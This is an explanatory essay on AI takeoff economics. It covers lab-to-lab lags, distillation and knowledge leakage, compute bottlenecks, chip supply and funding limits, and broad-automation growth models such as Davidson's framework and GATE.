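In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) describes Anthropic's risk report of August 2026, in which an unreleased system called Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent on a test of how well AI can substitute for the company's researchers. Mythos Preview scored 54.8 per cent. The possible reasons thezvi gives for holding Model 2 back include that it may be too dangerous to release and that releasing it might help other labs speed up.

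If the leader uses each model for two months before release and the follower releases its own at once, a public lag of three months means a real lag of five. If the follower instead waits a month, the real lag is four. Release dates therefore understate the lag whenever the leader holds its models back longer than the follower does, which is likely if the follower competes by giving its models away.

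The choice of tests also makes the lag look shorter. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds open models 4 to 6 months behind when the questions are public, but 8 to 10 months behind when they are private. Epoch AI thinks developers of open models may tune them more aggressively to public tests. The real lag could therefore quite plausibly be six months or more, even where the public figure is three or four.

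### How gains leak

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) asks how labs with little compute stay so close to the leaders. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (which makes the GLM models) combined. According to the article, there is no reason to expect poorer labs to discover new methods faster than richer ones, which have more chips for experiments and can pay more for talent. If so, much of what keeps the poorer labs close must come from the leaders.

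Rivals learn from a leading lab partly through its publications and partly by seeing that a thing can be done. DeepMind released limited information about AlphaFold 2, its program for predicting the shapes of proteins, yet a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several labs built their own within months, sometimes with several times less training compute. A rival that understood a new method on the day of release would still need perhaps three months for a training run. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days after the model it matched came out, so the company had probably done much of the work before it could see its rival's result.

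People also take methods with them when they change jobs, and researchers at different labs gossip. The evidence is mostly anecdotal, and knowledge flows into the leading labs as well as out of them. Researchers have left OpenAI for smaller companies such as Mistral, but many more leave universities for the richest labs. OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as the Chinese lab DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power. The leading labs may therefore gain as much from hiring as they lose, and they can read whatever their open competitors publish.

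A rival can also copy what a model does without learning how its makers built it. In distillation, a developer collects a strong model's answers and trains another model on them. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens, or fragments of text. About 4 billion are enough to pass on much of the reasoning ability of DeepSeek's R1 model. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation can reduce the compute a lab needs severalfold, but not tenfold. Smaller copies perform worse. R1 solved 79.8 per cent of a set of competition maths problems, while a copy with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6 per cent and one with 1.5 billion solved 28.9 per cent.

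Distillation doesn't fully explain how other labs keep up with the leader. Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3, came third on a widely used general index, and according to the newsletter Interconnects, copying American models contributed at most a small part of its ability. The leader can also limit distillation by keeping its best models to itself, but it would lose the revenue they would bring.

A lab that sells access to its model may even be selling the speed-up itself. *My picture of the present in AI* raises the possibility that most people at Google DeepMind use Anthropic's models, as part of a deal for computing power. A rival in that position could use the models for its own research without knowing how Anthropic trains them, and each better model Anthropic sold would speed up both companies.

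Shared suppliers spread gains more slowly. If a lab's AI helps a chip company design a better chip, the company will usually want to sell that chip to everyone, so the lab keeps an advantage only if it has ordered most of the supply. In Hoffman's model, likewise, every project can buy the hardware.

Theft would be much faster, because a thief who copies a model's parameters immediately gets the result of all the research behind it. Public lags can't show how much of this happens, since a stolen model and an independently developed one can have the same score. The thief would still need chips to run the model, and would have to steal again or do its own research to match the next version.

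*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development? (2026)* tries to measure how much of the difference between models comes from scale, shared technical progress, the developer's private technology and features of the individual model. By its estimates, private technology matters less for pushing the frontier than for building small, efficient models, where it matters about as much as shared progress. Leads at the frontier therefore seem to have depended more on compute than on private technology. That could change if AI starts to find new methods faster than they can leak to other developers.

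### What a three-month lead is worth

A lead that stays the same length in months can still become much more valuable. Suppose a lab is three months ahead of its only rival when the lab's research becomes five times as fast. The table shows where the two labs stand six months later, depending on when the rival's research speeds up by the same factor.

| When the rival speeds up | Leader's advantage, in months of progress at the old pace | Time since the leader was at the rival's level |
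|---|---|---|
| On the same day | 3 | 18 days |
| Three months later, when it reaches the same level | 15 | 3 months |
| Not during the six months | 27 | 5.4 months |

If the rival speeds up three months after the leader, it stays three months behind, but the leader now makes as much progress in three months as it used to make in 15. If only the leader speeds up, then in six months it makes 30 months' worth of progress at the old pace while the rival makes six, so its lead grows from three months' worth to 27.

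Ord warns that recursive self-improvement makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely by widening the gap in this way. The gap widens even more if progress keeps accelerating. For example, two labs might each have an r of 1.2 and a first doubling that takes one month, with one lab starting three months after the other. When the leader completes its tenth doubling of software efficiency, the follower has completed about five, so the leader's software is roughly 30 times as efficient. When efficiency doubled every six months, a three-month lead made the leader's software only 1.4 times as efficient.

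Published lags correspond to the last column of the table. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calls this the backward-looking gap and contrasts it with the forward-looking gap, the time a follower will need to reach the leader's present level. If only the leader speeds up, the backward-looking gap after six months is 5.4 months, within the range of today's estimates, but a rival still at the old pace would need 27 months to reach the leader's level at that point.

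The evidence favours the case in which rivals speed up too, a few months after the leader. Epoch AI found that the best ECI scores have risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as before. If the developers of open models had started three months behind and kept their old pace, they would have been more than a year behind by May 2026, but their average lag was four months. METR estimates that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. If other developers had not sped up, a three-month lag would have grown to about eight months by December 2026, but Raschka measured a lag of 93 days.

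Mozilla finds that the length of task open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, against 5.5 months for closed models. At those rates, open models would catch up in less than a year. The lags Epoch AI measures haven't shrunk as those rates would predict, so open models may not really be improving faster than closed ones, but Mozilla's estimates are still evidence that followers are improving.

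None of this proves that leaks caused the followers' acceleration. The followers also use AI agents in their own research, and several labs may have found the same methods independently. The effect on the leader is much the same, because its rivals accelerate either way. Unreleased models are a greater weakness in the evidence, since a lab could be extending its lead internally while its public lead stayed at three months. METR's lower estimate for all developers together, an acceleration of 1.4 times, is compatible with this, though METR has other explanations for it.

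A single-firm model can therefore still describe how fast the leading lab improves, but it must include a rival to forecast whether that lab will dominate. A follower three to six months behind goes through most of a two-year takeoff by the time the leader finishes, but may hardly have begun a three-month one. Epoch AI also expects labs with the most compute to be able to run more AI researchers, which could widen the gap even if the ratio between the labs' compute stays fixed. A rival may then still lack the chips to keep up, even if it learns every new method within months.

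## The chips and money a lab must get from outside

The leading lab has to buy its chips too, and it needs them both to run AI researchers and to test ideas. Testing an idea usually means training one model with a change and another without it, then comparing the two. The fixed-compute model leaves out these experiments, although a shortage of chips for them could leave much of a large AI workforce with little to do.

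### Researchers without experiments

Better research taste can make up for some missing experiments. Sceptics reply that labs must eventually test each promising idea in a large training run, however clever their researchers are. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, reduce this dispute to one number, the elasticity of substitution σ between research compute and research labour.

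They combine compute, K, and labour, L, into a single measure of research effort, F. If the two have equal weight, the formula is

F = (½ K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

and F takes the place of the number of researchers in the research equation. Suppose K and L both start at 1, so that F is also 1, and σ is 0.7. The exponent on L is then about −0.43, which means that the labour term shrinks towards zero as labour grows. With unlimited labour only the compute term remains, and F is (½)^(−2.33), or about 5. A lab with infinitely many researchers and a fixed stock of chips would do only five times as much effective research as before.

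The ceiling depends heavily on σ.

| Elasticity of substitution | Research effort with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 17 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |

The four cases are hard to tell apart when labour grows tenfold, and differ clearly only when it grows a thousandfold. No lab has experienced an increase that large, so past data are a poor guide to what would happen at that scale.

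A ceiling of five would still allow a large burst of progress. If a lab whose software efficiency doubles every six months got unlimited AI labour, with λ at 1 and β at 0.5, its software would become about 25 times as efficient in 14 months, compared with five times at the old pace. By then new ideas would be so much harder to find that growth would have slowed to its original rate, and it would keep slowing.

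Whitfill and Wu work out the conditions for a software-only explosion when compute is fixed. If σ is above one, r must exceed one, as usual. If σ is exactly one, r multiplied by labour's weight in research must exceed one. Ho and Whitfill put compute at about two thirds of labs' research spending, which leaves labour a weight of one third. An explosion would then need an r above 3, but their central estimate for language models is 1.9. If σ is below one, β must be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu think this implausible, because a fixed team of human researchers would then be enough to produce an explosion.

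### Two estimates that disagree

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how four labs (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) responded as compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages between 2014 and 2024. Compute and researchers are substitutes if labs used over 1 per cent more compute per employee for each 1 per cent fall in compute's relative price. They estimated σ at 2.58, which is comfortably high enough for a software-only explosion.

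In a second version, they replaced compute with the number of experiments a lab can run at close to the size of its largest models, and the estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity makes no sense in their model, but the figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would make experiments and researchers perfect complements. The estimate fell because, although a unit of compute got cheaper, frontier models grew so fast that an experiment of frontier size became more expensive relative to wages. Labs spent a rising share of their money on compute, which looks like a shift towards a cheaper input in the first version but like paying more for an input they couldn't do without in the second.

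Neither estimate is very convincing. If the first version were right, adding the size of training runs to the calculation should have made no difference, but it made an enormous one. The second version rests on a guess about how much compute labs spend on research. Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI's research compute cost a third as much as its training compute in 2024 and applied that ratio to every lab in every year, which makes the number of frontier experiments constant by assumption. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10 per cent. An error in the ratio would not matter if it were the same every year, but nobody knows whether it was. There are also only 27 observations, and some use wages pieced together from job advertisements.

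Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed, and say it is unclear whether experiments have to grow along with frontier models. A lot depends on how well researchers can predict the behaviour of a large model from a small one. If a lab can learn as much from a run a thousandth of the size, it can do a thousand experiments with the compute it would have used for one. Whitfill and Wu hold this skill at prediction fixed. If AI systems are much better at it than human researchers, a lab could get more useful experiments out of the same chips.

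Ho and Whitfill argue that experiments would settle more than further statistical analysis of old data. They suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much progress each group makes. They also suggest testing whether algorithms discovered in small training runs still work in large ones. Few organisations could afford the largest of these tests. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI agents instead of human staff to cut the cost, or asking research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

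In a small experiment, METR had AI agents try to speed up the training of a small language model, and counted the cost of both the agents and their experiments. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. People working on the same problem spent around $2,500 on labour for each 1 per cent gain, and their returns diminished much more slowly. The result suggests that more AI effort soon stops helping, but it doesn't show whether the agents lacked compute or good ideas.

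### Gains that appear only at large scale

Compute may also limit software progress by determining how much a new algorithm helps. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, began with an estimate that algorithms for training language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They then tried to find the improvements responsible.

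Researchers took a small transformer and removed one modern feature at a time, measuring how much extra compute it then needed to reach the same standard. Removing a feature usually less than doubled the compute needed. Together, the changes since the LSTM, an older design that the transformer replaced, made training 7.9 times more efficient. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped. Even with generous allowances for things the researchers did not test, such as better data, the total gain at small scale stayed below a hundredfold.

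Most of the missing gain seems to depend on scale. When Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs at several sizes, the transformer's advantage grew from 7.9 times at a modest standard of performance to 29 times at a higher one. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023 gives an advantage of 352 times. A better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data added a factor of 3.7 at that scale. Together, these two changes account for 88 per cent of the progress the researchers could explain, measured in doublings.

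Estimates of r may therefore include gains that came from buying chips rather than from research. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of ever larger models with the same design, a transformer split into specialised parts. The algorithms appear to improve by 63 per cent a year when the models are compared with an LSTM, but not at all when they are compared with an ordinary transformer, because they are always twice as efficient as it is. Cunningham and colleagues convert the historical findings to efficiency growth of about 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale and 1.5-fold at small scale. If research effort tripled every year, these rates give an r of 0.83 and 0.37, both too low for an explosion.

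A lab that stopped buying chips today, however, would keep its very large existing stock, so a new design that suited large models would deliver its full benefit at once. The lab would lose only the further benefit it used to get from running existing designs on more compute each year. The right value of r for such a lab is hard to infer from either figure.

Cunningham and colleagues offer a second reply. Labs expected their compute to keep growing, so they had good reason to look for algorithms that work well at large scale. If chips became permanently scarce, labs would instead look for algorithms that do more with small runs, as university researchers already do. Economists call this kind of shift directed technical change. The reply is reasonable, but nobody has shown how many such algorithms exist.

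Gundlach and colleagues tested models with at most 29 million parameters, so their figure of 352 is a long extrapolation, and their study does not cover reasoning models. Their result is more worrying for the discovery of new algorithms than for any particular value of r, because an algorithm that is transformative at large scale may look ordinary in a small test. A lab with too few chips for large tests could discard it.

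### If compute sets the pace

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, follow the bottleneck argument to its limit by assuming that experimental compute is the only input to software research. Software efficiency then grows r times as fast as experimental compute. A model's ability depends on training compute multiplied by software efficiency. If a lab's training and experimental compute both grow at a rate g, this product grows at

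g + r × g = (1 + r) × g

They assume that METR's measure of task length rises as a power of the product. Its growth rate is then proportional to g, so halving the growth of compute halves the growth of task length. If r is one, half of the progress comes directly from larger training runs and half from algorithms that researchers could find only because they had more compute.

Using OpenAI's compute projections from 2025, in which growth slows from about 2028, they forecast that AI would complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033, compared with 2029 under a simple extrapolation of the trend. At an 80% success rate, the delay was seven years. Those dates are now too late, because the forecast assumed that task length doubles every seven months, and it has been doubling much faster. The proportional rule doesn't depend on the dates. Their test of the rule on two families of models supports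 the link between training compute and task length but can't show that compute limits research. They also state that their starting assumption excludes a software-only explosion.

If they are even roughly right, a lab can't accelerate for long unless its supply of chips accelerates too. AI might help with that, but it would have to do so largely through other companies.

### From better software to more factories

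*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), a note from the research organisation Forethought, distinguishes three feedback loops through which AI can improve itself. Better AI can write better software, design better chips, and control the robots that build more chips. The note examines whether each loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself once AI does all the relevant work.

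| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Estimated r | Chance of acceleration from this loop alone | Chance with the loops above it included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms, training methods and synthetic data | around 1, possibly slightly higher | 50% | – |
| Chip technology | Research and design at firms such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML | around 4, before a discount for physical limits | 65% | 75% |
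| Chip production | Building chips and chip factories | above 1 | 80% | 90% |

The estimate for chip technology starts from Davidson's r of about 5 for AI chips, which counts all spending on hardware research. Human thought makes up perhaps 60 per cent of that spending, which brings r down to 3. Forethought then doubles r to 6, because a better chip lets a lab train a cleverer AI as well as run more copies, and cuts it to 4 because the easiest improvements come first. The doubling is a guess, but without it the same one-third cut would still give 2. Forethought lowers its odds because current chip designs may be close to their physical limits, which is a more serious doubt than the doubling.

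For production, r starts at about one, because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots. Improving the robots raises r further. Scarcer minerals would lower it, though in the past better extraction methods have more than made up for scarcity. This requires robots that can do every job in a chip factory and at its suppliers, and no such robots exist yet.

These odds are rough judgements, and Forethought sets aside regulation and other human obstacles. They still pose a problem for single-firm models, because the software loop is the most likely to fit inside a lab but the least likely to sustain itself. The production loop is the most likely to sustain itself, but it is also the slowest and depends on construction, mining and electricity. To assess the loops together, Forethought simply adds their values of r.

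The loops would also give power to different groups. A lab that can speed up progress through software alone needs little from outsiders once it has its chips, so it could keep most of the advantage for as long as its methods stayed secret. If progress depends on chip technology, the lab must share the gains with companies in several countries. Nvidia designs chips in the United States, TSMC manufactures them mostly in Taiwan, and ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines in the Netherlands. Any of them could raise its prices or sell to a rival. If progress depends on production, countries with plenty of factories, land and electricity gain influence even if their own labs are behind.

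### How fast the chip supply can grow

For now, people run the chip industry, and they have expanded it very quickly. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate from Epoch AI that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, a lab with a constant share of that capacity has more than ten times as much after two years. To grow faster, it has to get chips that would otherwise go to someone else.

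In *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) estimate that US spending on AI compute grew by over 140 per cent a year in 2024 and 2025, while raw capacity grew by over 200 per cent. Taking both figures at their minimum, spending rose 2.4-fold a year and capacity threefold, so each dollar bought only about 25 per cent more compute than the year before. Roughly four fifths of the growth in compute, measured in doublings, therefore came from higher spending.

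Money also takes time to turn into working chips. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold expansion all at once, and prefer to pay for a tenfold expansion, see what it earns, and then decide about the next. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sought $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip manufacturers reacted with disbelief. Compute grows 3.2-fold a year if each tenfold step takes two years, but only 2.2-fold if larger projects take three years to build, even if investors remain enthusiastic. A speaker in Epoch AI's *AI in 2040* expected the recent growth of about fivefold a year to slow within two years, and thought it had probably begun to slow already.

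Chips, memory, buildings and electricity are also strong complements, so a shortage of any one can delay a data centre. Other obstacles are political. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 data centre projects in the United States, according to an *Economist* report that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Cancelled projects over the previous three years were worth $85 billion. That is less than a tenth of what Anthropic alone has committed to spend, so cancellations have not yet reduced total spending much. They could matter more if opposition spreads to places with spare electricity, since developers can't easily move projects to places without it.

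### When one lab's orders move the price

A lab can try to overcome these limits by paying more. If output in Cunningham and colleagues' model represents one firm's revenue, the lab's sales pay for its chips. But the model assumes that compute accumulates in proportion to output. For a single firm, this holds only while its purchases have little effect on prices.

Suppose the number of chips for sale next year is fixed, and a lab that buys 1 per cent of them doubles its budget while other buyers spend the same as before. Total spending and the price of chips both rise by 1 per cent, so the lab gets 98 per cent more chips. If the lab already buys 30 per cent of the supply, doubling its budget raises the price by 30 per cent, and it gets only 54 per cent more. If every buyer doubles its budget, the price doubles and nobody gets more chips. A feedback loop through revenue can therefore be strong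 for one small lab but have no effect across the industry until manufacturers expand production.

Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $17 billion in the third, according to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. The company published its accounts in early November in an amended filing for its planned public share offering. Quarterly growth slowed from about 144 per cent to 47 per cent, but even the slower rate would multiply revenue by 4.7 in a year if it lasted.

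Operating expenses grew faster, from $10.6 billion to $17.5 billion, turning an operating profit of $974 million into a loss of $567 million. Anthropic mainly blamed the compute it had bought on short contracts, which "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its long-term deals. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, puts that bill at $5 billion, more than a quarter of all operating expenses. The accounts show that a lab in a hurry couldn't buy extra compute at the price it paid for the rest. They don't prove that Anthropic's own orders drove prices up, since some of the premium may be the normal price of a short contract. The loss was also partly due to $2 billion of charges for matching employees' donations.

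To get cheaper compute, Anthropic has committed to spending $895.4 billion, most of it on computing and infrastructure. Of this, $70 billion is due within 12 months, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). At the third quarter's rate, the company's revenue would be $68 billion a year, slightly less than the amount due in the next 12 months, and it would take about 13 years of revenue to cover the full commitment. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) adds that the total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated compute payments.

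Anthropic can meet these commitments only if its revenue keeps growing fast or investors keep funding it. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, enough to cover about two years of payments at the coming year's rate. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that customers can leave at any time, but the company must still pay for its compute. Competition also lets customers keep part of the gain from better AI. Price cuts on new models and contract discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. A single-firm model in which revenue pays for chips therefore needs assumptions about at least the price of chips, the behaviour of rivals and how long investors will keep funding the firm.

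### The limit of world output

Even patient investors can fund a lab only up to a limit that it can't change by itself, because all the money comes from the world's output. Suppose a lab spends $70 billion in 2027, about what Anthropic has committed to pay over the coming year, and its spending then grows tenfold every two years. World output is roughly $120 trillion a year, and the table holds it constant for simplicity.

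| Year | Annual spending | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $70 billion | 0.06% |
| 2029 | $700 billion | 0.6% |
| 2031 | $7 trillion | 6% |
| 2033 | $70 trillion | 58% |

Within another year, the lab would be spending more than the world produces. Normal economic growth would delay this by only a few months. The trend would have to break well before then, since the world invests only about a quarter of its output in everything from houses to railways, and by 2031 the lab would need nearly a quarter of that investment. If the lab started from a tenth of the spending, its spending would reach world output only two years later. At the 140 per cent annual growth that Korinek and McKelvey measured, spending would reach world output in eight and a half years instead of six and a half.

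Other extrapolations run into the same limit. If training costs kept growing as they did between 2016 and 2023, a single model would cost nearly $6 trillion in 2035, which World Commerce Review's *The tension between AI and productivity* considers implausible. AI spending is already visible in national accounts. The Overshoot's *The Macro Impact of AI on GDP* estimates that growth in AI-related investment by five technology companies since mid-2023 was equivalent to about 10 per cent of the increase in the dollar value of US GDP over two years.

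Cunningham and colleagues list running "out of GDP" among the best arguments against a lasting acceleration. Once AI's share of world output stops rising, spending on AI can grow only as fast as output, about 3 per cent a year after inflation. If each dollar still bought 25 per cent more compute every year, compute would grow 1.3-fold a year instead of threefold. Under Whitfill and colleagues' proportional rule, AI capabilities would then improve a little under a quarter as fast as before.

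This limit would not affect a software-only explosion that finishes in 2028, when the money is still available. It may be the most important constraint on a takeoff that takes ten years. Spending could keep growing tenfold every two years only if world output more than tripled every year, which would require AI to do most of the work in the economy, not just the research at a single lab.

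## Broad automation as the engine of growth: Erdil and Barnett's argument and the GATE model

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett make the strongest case for treating the whole economy as the system that takes off. They think AI could speed up economic growth tenfold or more, mainly by taking over ordinary jobs. They expect research to play only a minor part, even after AI can do all of it.

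They were arguing against the view that scientific research is one of the main ways AI will benefit the world, which is common among the heads of AI labs, including Amodei, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Erdil and Barnett agree that an AI that did all research and nothing else would add at least a few percentage points to annual growth, but they deny that research would be the most valuable use of such an AI.

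### How much growth comes from research

Their first piece of evidence is US productivity growth between 1988 and 2022, when output per hour of work rose by about 1.9 per cent a year. Around half of this came from capital deepening, meaning that each worker had more equipment. Another 0.8 percentage points came from total factor productivity, the growth that remains after counting additional labour and capital. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes about 0.2 of those points to research paid for by private firms, and Erdil and Barnett put the contribution of public research at roughly another 0.2. Research therefore accounts for 0.4 of the 1.9 points, or about 20 per cent. Much of the rest of the growth in total factor productivity came from better management, practice on the job and the spread of existing knowledge.

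The 20 per cent is probably too low, since firms buy more equipment partly because productivity has risen. In a standard growth model where labour has an elasticity of 0.6, productivity gains of 0.4 per cent a year eventually raise output per worker by 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67 per cent a year. That would be about 35 per cent of the American growth, still a minority.

Their second piece of evidence is that the economy spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. Erdil and Barnett put the elasticity of output to labour at 0.6, roughly five times the elasticity to research. On those figures, doubling all labour would raise output by 52 per cent, and doubling research would raise it by about 9 per cent. Under an assumption from the economics literature that is more generous to research, that it causes all growth in total factor productivity, the elasticity to research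 is still only about 0.3, half that of labour.

These totals don't show where the first AI workers would be most useful. An AI workforce large enough to double research labour would increase total labour by only 5 per cent. With output elasticities of 0.12 for research labour and 0.6 for labour as a whole, it would raise output by about 9 per cent if it did research and 3 per cent if it did other work. The 9 per cent is too high, since research also needs equipment and its benefits take time, but the gap is wide enough that research could still be the better first use. If the AI workforce were as large as the entire human one, other work would raise output more, by 52 per cent against 44 for research. Erdil and Barnett's conclusion therefore fits a world where AI labour is abundant better than one where it is still scarce.

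AI companies may still prefer to automate ordinary work from the start. Most of the benefit of research goes to people other than the firm that paid for it, whereas a firm that automates its accounts keeps the savings. Erdil and Barnett therefore expect AI companies to earn most of their revenue outside research, and advise them to build systems that can use office software before systems that reason like Nobel laureates.

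### Which jobs AI can take over first

The totals would matter less if AI could do research many years before it could do other work. Erdil and Barnett argue that the reverse is more likely. They use medical scientists as an example. O*NET, a survey-based database of American occupations, lists 14 tasks for the job and scores each for importance. Erdil and Barnett asked which of these tasks a system could do with abstract reasoning alone, in which they include writing, coding and proving theorems.

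They counted six: standardising drug dosages, teaching, writing journal articles, applying for grants, and two kinds of consultation with other professionals. Only standardising dosages is among the five most important tasks, which also include handling toxic materials safely and preparing tissue samples. They then used the language model GPT-4.5 to sort the tasks of 12 common research occupations by whether they needed abstract reasoning, complex computer use or physical presence. Much of this work also needed more than reasoning.

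An AI that could do all of a researcher's job would have to run long projects, work with colleagues, use software and handle equipment. Erdil and Barnett infer that such an AI could also do most other jobs. They expect simpler AI systems to replace many workers across many industries before AI fully takes over research. The public would then notice AI, and probably change its mind about it, well before growth took off.

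Some of their labels are debatable. For instance, they classed planning and directing studies as requiring more than abstract reasoning, though much of that task is thinking and writing. More seriously, medical science is a poor guide to AI research, which rarely involves handling physical objects. In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson gives this as one reason to expect AI research to be among the first kinds of work that AI takes over. Code also provides plenty of training data, and AI researchers know their own work best. They can use a new tool without finding customers or satisfying a regulator.

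High pay and tolerance for error are also reasons to expect AI research to be automated early. If the first capable AI workers are expensive to run, firms will use them where human salaries are highest, and AI researchers earn a great deal. Research also tolerates errors better than surgery does, because a lab can benefit from a system that has one excellent idea among a hundred bad ones, provided it can test them cheaply.

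### Davidson's earlier model of research and the economy

Two years before Erdil and Barnett wrote, Davidson (2023) put AI research, chip research and the wider economy into one model in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. According to *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the model combines an earlier method for forecasting AI from computing power with economists' models of automation.

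Davidson asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily do 20 per cent of the world's cognitive work to AI that could readily do all of it. "Readily" means that firms could profitably make the change within a year. His best guess was that training the second kind of AI would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as training the first, though he thought anything from ten times to 100 million times was plausible. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by software efficiency.

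| What the calculation includes | Years from 20 to 100 per cent |
|---|---|
| Simple estimate of human investment, with no help from AI | 8 |
| Fuller account of investment and its bottlenecks, with no help from AI | 12 |
| The fuller account, with AI speeding up research and growth | 5 |
| Median when all the assumptions vary | 3 |

Help from AI cuts the time from 12 years to five by improving software and chips and by enlarging the economy, which can then spend more on training. Davidson calculated that AI able to do 20 per cent of cognitive work could add about $10 trillion a year to world output. At the time, the world spent only about $100 billion a year on chip research and $20 billion on AI software research. Automating ordinary work could therefore pay for a huge expansion of research, even if research were the direct cause of faster AI progress.

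The order in which tasks are automated also affects the speed of takeoff. Davidson's median fell from about four years to three once he allowed that AI research might be easier to automate than the rest of the economy. By the time AI can do 20 per cent of all cognitive work, it may already be doing most of the research that improves it.

The results vary widely, and one simulation in ten gave less than ten months while one in ten gave more than 12 years. The model's median date for AI able to do all cognitive work, 2043, came from very high estimates of the compute required and now looks late. Davidson also separated what AI could do from its effect on the economy. He expected the first to take about three years and the second about ten, because firms would be slow to adopt AI.

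### GATE, step by step

Erdil later started the Epoch AI project that produced GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous), a model of the world economy, and Barnett helped write up the model and choose its numbers. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) introduced it with an interactive version. In the model, investment buys compute, compute lets AI do more tasks, and the additional output pays for more investment.

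The first step is investment, in which an imaginary planner divides the world's output between consumption, ordinary capital and AI to give an average household the greatest benefit over time. Money for AI can buy chips or pay for research into better chips and software. Research follows the same kind of equation as in the single-firm models, with spending in place of the number of researchers. Epoch AI sets the returns to research at 5.2 for hardware and 1.25 for software. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), explains that better software improves every installed chip, while better hardware designs improve only new chips.

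Buying chips quickly is expensive in the model. With the default settings, adding chips at 10 per cent of the existing stock a year costs about 1.3 times the normal price, and adding them at 100 per cent costs ten times. This looks too steep. Epoch AI estimates that compute has grown 3.3-fold a year. Under this formula, buyers would have had to pay around 20 times the normal price for that growth, and they have paid far less.

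The second step turns compute into automation. The planner uses some of the effective compute to train AI and the rest to run it. The share of tasks that AI can do, f, starts at 10 per cent and stays there until training passes a threshold. After that, each tenfold increase in effective training compute adds about 15 percentage points. Once training compute reaches roughly 10^36.5 operations, AI can do everything that people are paid to do. The remaining compute determines how many digital workers there are for each task. Matching one person on the hardest task takes a billion times as much compute as on the easiest.

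In the third step, digital and human workers produce output together with ordinary capital:

Y = T^0.65 × K^0.35

Y is output, K is capital and T is the combined labour on all tasks. The tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.61, so the tasks that still need people limit T, as they do in Tadepalli's model of research. If displaced workers move to those tasks, unlimited AI labour can raise T to at most about 2.5 times what people could manage alone when it covers 30 per cent of tasks, and at most about 3.7 times when it covers 40 per cent.

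Growth depends on how quickly automation rises. If it goes from 30 to 40 per cent in a single year, the higher limit allows output to grow by about 29 per cent with no new capital. If the same rise takes ten years, it adds only 2.6 per cent a year.

Part of the new output then goes into more chips, research and ordinary capital, and the loop starts again. As in Hanson's model of machine intelligence, the economy can add workers by building computers.

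### What GATE's simulations show

In the main simulations, growth accelerates long before AI can do all tasks. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth in world output can exceed 20 per cent a year when AI can do only 30 per cent of tasks. Growth above 30 per cent a year requires AI to be able to do roughly 50 to 70 per cent of them.

They didn't believe the model's dates, and called the default run's 23 per cent growth in the world economy in 2027 extremely unlikely. So they added three obstacles: developers captured only part of the benefit of their research, investors thought there was a 50 per cent chance that AI would never automate more than 30 per cent of tasks, and workers could never move to a new task. With all three, growth was still 12 per cent a year when AI could do 40 per cent of tasks, about as fast as the East Asian economies at their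 peak. Around full automation, it again exceeded 30 per cent.

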